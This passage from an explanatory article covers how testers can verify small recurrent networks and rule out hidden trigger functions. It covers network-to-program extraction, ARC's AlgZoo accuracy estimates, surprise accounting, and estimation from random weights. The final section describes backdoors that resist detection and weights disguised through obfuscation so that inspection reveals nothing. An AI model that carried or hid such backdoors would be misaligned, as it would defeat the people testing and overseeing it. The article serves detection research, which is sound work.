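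A large network has too many hidden states to list individually, so verifiers describe them more coarsely, for example by a range for each unit. If the description is too coarse, the proof fails. In the two-unit network, the next value of the first entry before clipping is p − 2q plus 0 or 1. If we know only that both entries lie between 0 and 1, this value could be anything from −2 to 2. The ranges therefore allow the output to change at any step, although it never does.

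Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2021), in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, learned a finite-state machine from the network and used it as the simpler description. A program checks the machine for inputs that violate the property and runs any it finds on the network to see whether the network violates the property too. If it finds none, the tester still needs evidence that the machine and the network agree.

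### Turning the network into a program

Another approach is to replace the network with a short program that people can read and verify. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on 62 simple tasks with lists of numbers and tried to convert each one into Python code automatically.

The method first searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, and looks for a pattern in the hidden states. In the network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters, which correspond to two bits: the current digit of the sum and the carry. The method then tabulates how the bits change at each step and searches for the shortest formula that fits.

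The result was the procedure children learn for adding on paper. At each place, the program adds the two digits and the carry. The new digit is 1 if one or three of these bits are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. For 3 + 1, it reads the digits from the right:

| Place | Digits | Old carry | Digit of the sum | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
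| 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This gives 100, which is 4 in binary. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any size correctly. The network took pairs of ten-bit numbers, so a tester could have tried all 2^20 (about a million) possible inputs. But tests on ten-bit numbers could not have established what the program does with longer ones.

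The proof applies only to the program. On longer numbers, the network's hidden states might drift out of their clusters, just as the count in the trained LSTM decayed on long strings. It would therefore be safest to run the program instead of the network. This would also remove a hidden function whose trigger never occurred in the recorded runs, because the program is built only from those runs.

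The method succeeded on 32 of the 62 tasks. It failed to recover addition in any base from 3 to 7, although the networks had learned it. Sometimes noise in the hidden states caused a few wrong entries in the table of transitions, so no simple formula fitted. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stored information in continuous values, so there were no clusters to find. The networks were all small, and no task required a hidden state with more than 81 entries.

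### The smallest AlgZoo network

Recovering a program is one way to understand a network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, instead judges understanding by whether someone can calculate a network's accuracy from its weights. In January 2026, it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases for this standard. The recurrent networks that ARC studied most closely read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest.

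| Hidden units | Sequence length | Weights | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Fully |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly |

With two numbers, the task is to point to the smaller one. ARC built a perfect network for this by hand. If its hidden state is (p, q) and the next number is x, the new hidden state is

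- first entry: −p + q + x
- second entry: p − q − x

with negative values replaced by 0. At the end, the first position gets the score p − q and the second gets q − p, and the higher score wins. For the numbers 0.5 and 1.2, the hidden state goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) and then to (0.7, 0). The scores are 0.7 and −0.7, so the network correctly picks the first position. In general, the two scores are the second number minus the first and the first minus the second, so the answer is always right.

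The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights match less exactly. The difference between its scores is a₀ times the first number minus a₁ times the second, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which hidden units are on. Plotting the two numbers as a point in the plane gives six sectors, each with its own a₀ and a₁. In four of them, the answer is always right because the correct coefficient is larger. The other two contain the line where the numbers are equal, and there a₀ and a₁ must be equal for the answer to always be right. In the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048.

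The network therefore makes mistakes only if the two numbers differ by less than about one part in 2,000. ARC draws the inputs from a bell curve, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely. The pairs the network gets wrong form two thin wedges with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 radians, out of 2π for the full circle. That gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

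This estimate is mechanistic, meaning that it follows from the structure of the network. An estimate from sampling depends on the assumption that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. Here the analysis also shows exactly where the errors are. Apart from rounding, it rules out with certainty any hidden function outside those two wedges, including one with a trigger that random tests would never hit.

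### Surprise accounting

Not every calculation from the weights amounts to understanding. ARC notes that, without looking at the weights, one could estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. At the other extreme, a huge calculation that handles every case separately would be accurate but would hardly explain anything.

Surprise accounting measures this in bits. A fact that had a 1/2^k chance of being true counts as k bits of surprise. The total is the surprise of the facts the explanation relies on, plus any surprise about the accuracy that remains after the explanation. For the smallest network, none remains because the estimate is almost exact, and the facts in the explanation add up to about 40 bits.

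| Fact read from the weights | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten weights, and whether each of four is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four sectors | 4 |
| Two coefficients agree to one part in 2^11, in each of two sectors | 22 |

ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. It considers 40 bits plausible for this network, since training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal. The upper limit is the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is 320 for ten 32-bit weights. A case-by-case analysis of a network that runs for more steps would soon exceed such a limit, because the number of sectors grows exponentially with the number of steps.

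Even the network with 32 weights needs more than a case-by-case analysis. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's units to reduce the number of cases, and obtained estimates about as efficient as sampling. ARC also used this work to construct a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

### The network with 432 weights

For the 16-unit network, ARC looked for units with a recognisable job. Units 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 takes the sum of the two old values. Unit 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or 0 if this is negative. Unit 7 does the reverse and takes the old sum minus the new number, or 0. On the sequence 1, 3, 2, 5, the rules give:

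| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Units 2 + 4 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The fourth column is the largest number so far, and unit 7 gives how far the latest number falls below it. Units 1 and 6 make a similar comparison but leave out one of the earlier numbers. Such values are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and it reached 99% accuracy. But that network has 22 hidden units and the trained one has 16, so the trained network can't be an exact copy of it.

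The remaining 11 units have many connections and no obvious role. The rules for the five units are only approximate, and ARC has not worked out how their errors combine. ARC could not turn this partial explanation into a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy.

Sampling is hard to beat on such a small network. Running the network on one sequence takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a million random sequences take about three billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. The estimate would typically be within 0.02 percentage points of the true accuracy. ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that is as precise as sampling for the same amount of computing, and says it would consider finding one a major breakthrough.

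In the comments on ARC's post, several readers tried to explain the network. One showed that the inputs to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 are almost entirely a combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. Another, Keane, sorted the units into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons" and worked out which units are on at each step after a large number arrives. With that pattern fixed, the network is linear and much easier to analyse. Keane also found that the network makes no errors if all numbers except the two largest are set to 0, so its 4.7% error rate must depend on the smaller numbers.

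These findings describe much of what the network does, but they rely partly on observing its behavior on examples. A mechanistic estimate would have to derive the same regularities from the weights. No one appears to have done this yet. ARC has since published posts on random networks and on its general plans, but none reports a solution. When ARC announced a related contest in mid-2026, it still described such estimates for trained networks as "challenging, even for tiny models".

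### Estimates for random weights

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies feedforward networks with random weights. Without running the network on any inputs, its method calculates the average value of each unit in the first layer, how the units vary together, and further statistics that measure how far their distribution is from a bell curve. It then uses these to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and so on to the output.

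Across a wide range of computing budgets, this method did better than sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events, which matter most for hidden functions.

The method gets worse as the number of layers grows, and a recurrent network that reads 1,000 letters is in effect 1,000 layers deep. In the first phase of ARC's contest, the networks had 32 layers of 256 units. *Predicting a network without running*, an account by the contestant jamesrahenry, reports that well-chosen samples did better there than calculation from the weights. The contestant's measurements suggest that calculation does better up to about 24 layers at a width of 64, and beyond 48 layers at a width of 1,024. The second phase uses wider networks with only 16 layers. It closes on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the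 ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Recurrent networks are also harder because the theorems assume that every layer has its own independent random weights, whereas a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step.

Even a method as precise as random sampling might miss a password. ARC measures precision by the average squared error, and *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that guessing a probability of 0 for a very rare event already gives a tiny squared error. For a random ten-letter password, that guess has a squared error of about 5 × 10^−29. An estimate from a million samples has an average squared error of about 7 × 10^−21, more than 100 million times larger. But a tester who relied on the guess would wrongly conclude that no password exists.

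### How much a tester has to understand

The AlgZoo results suggest that researchers are far from fully understanding useful networks. If the methods tried so far cannot fully explain a network with 432 weights, they seem hopeless for one with millions. ARC considers fully understanding its small networks practically a prerequisite for understanding large language models in the same sense. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director writes that one can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a given kind of maths problem, but cannot predict this from how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete.

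But a tester may not need to understand the whole network to rule out one specified behaviour. For example, a tester might worry that the 432-weight network behaves differently when all its inputs are in the thousands. The network's rule has no constants, and replacing negative values with 0 works the same at every scale. So multiplying all the inputs by 1,000 multiplies all the scores by 1,000, and the highest score stays the highest. Apart from rounding, this rules out any trigger that depends only on the overall size of the inputs, even though nobody knows what 11 of the units do.

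A similar argument can show that a network's memory is limited. Suppose the matrix V shrinks the difference between any two hidden states to at most 0.9 times its size, and the function σ never increases differences. If two copies of the network start in different hidden states and then read the same 200 letters, the difference between them shrinks to less than a billionth of its original size. A trigger from more than 200 steps ago can therefore have almost no effect on the current output. Checking that V shrinks differences this much takes one standard calculation, even for a network with thousands of units. But networks that have to remember something for a long time, such as the two-unit network, will fail the check.

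Partial knowledge can also make sampling far more effective. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions at once, each with a one-in-a-million probability. A tester who samples directly needs about 10^18 inputs to see the failure once. But if the tester can show from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, about a hundred million samples are enough to estimate each probability to within roughly 10%. The tester can then multiply the three estimates to get the probability of failure.

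Studies of larger recurrent networks have found structure that might support such arguments. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 50 to 200 units, with random noise as input, to imitate processes that switch at random between a few hidden conditions. The hidden state moved around a loop, lingering in slow regions that correspond to different outputs. A small group of units, called kick neurons, started the transitions between regions, and interventions on these units confirmed their role. A tester who wanted to rule out a particular unwanted transition could start with the kick neurons instead of examining every unit.

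Torre and colleagues also found that without input, the hidden state settled at the same point from every random start they tried. If this were true of every possible start, a long enough period without input would erase any trace of a trigger from the hidden state. But random starts may miss a small set of hidden states from which the network goes somewhere else, and a planted function could use those states. Guaranteeing that every start leads to the same point would require a proof from the weights. Torre and colleagues describe a full understanding of recurrent networks as an open problem.

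These arguments exclude only behaviours that the tester has thought of. Ruling out every departure from the specification requires a proof or analysis as complete as those for the two-unit and 10-weight networks. So far, researchers have managed this only for very small networks or for programs that replace them.

### Weights that someone has disguised

All of this becomes harder if whoever made the network wants to mislead the tester. Bogdanov and colleagues' result, described earlier, shows that some backdoors are undetectable even to testers who see the weights. An overview that ARC published in June 2026 describes a more general obstacle, indistinguishability obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone disguised a network's weights this way, white-box access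 would add practically nothing to black-box access.

ARC proposes to solve this by watching training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears in the weights. This is only a plan so far, and ARC says in the same overview that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to use such structure. The method would also help only people who can observe the training. A buyer who receives a finished network has no such record and would have to trust the supplier's.
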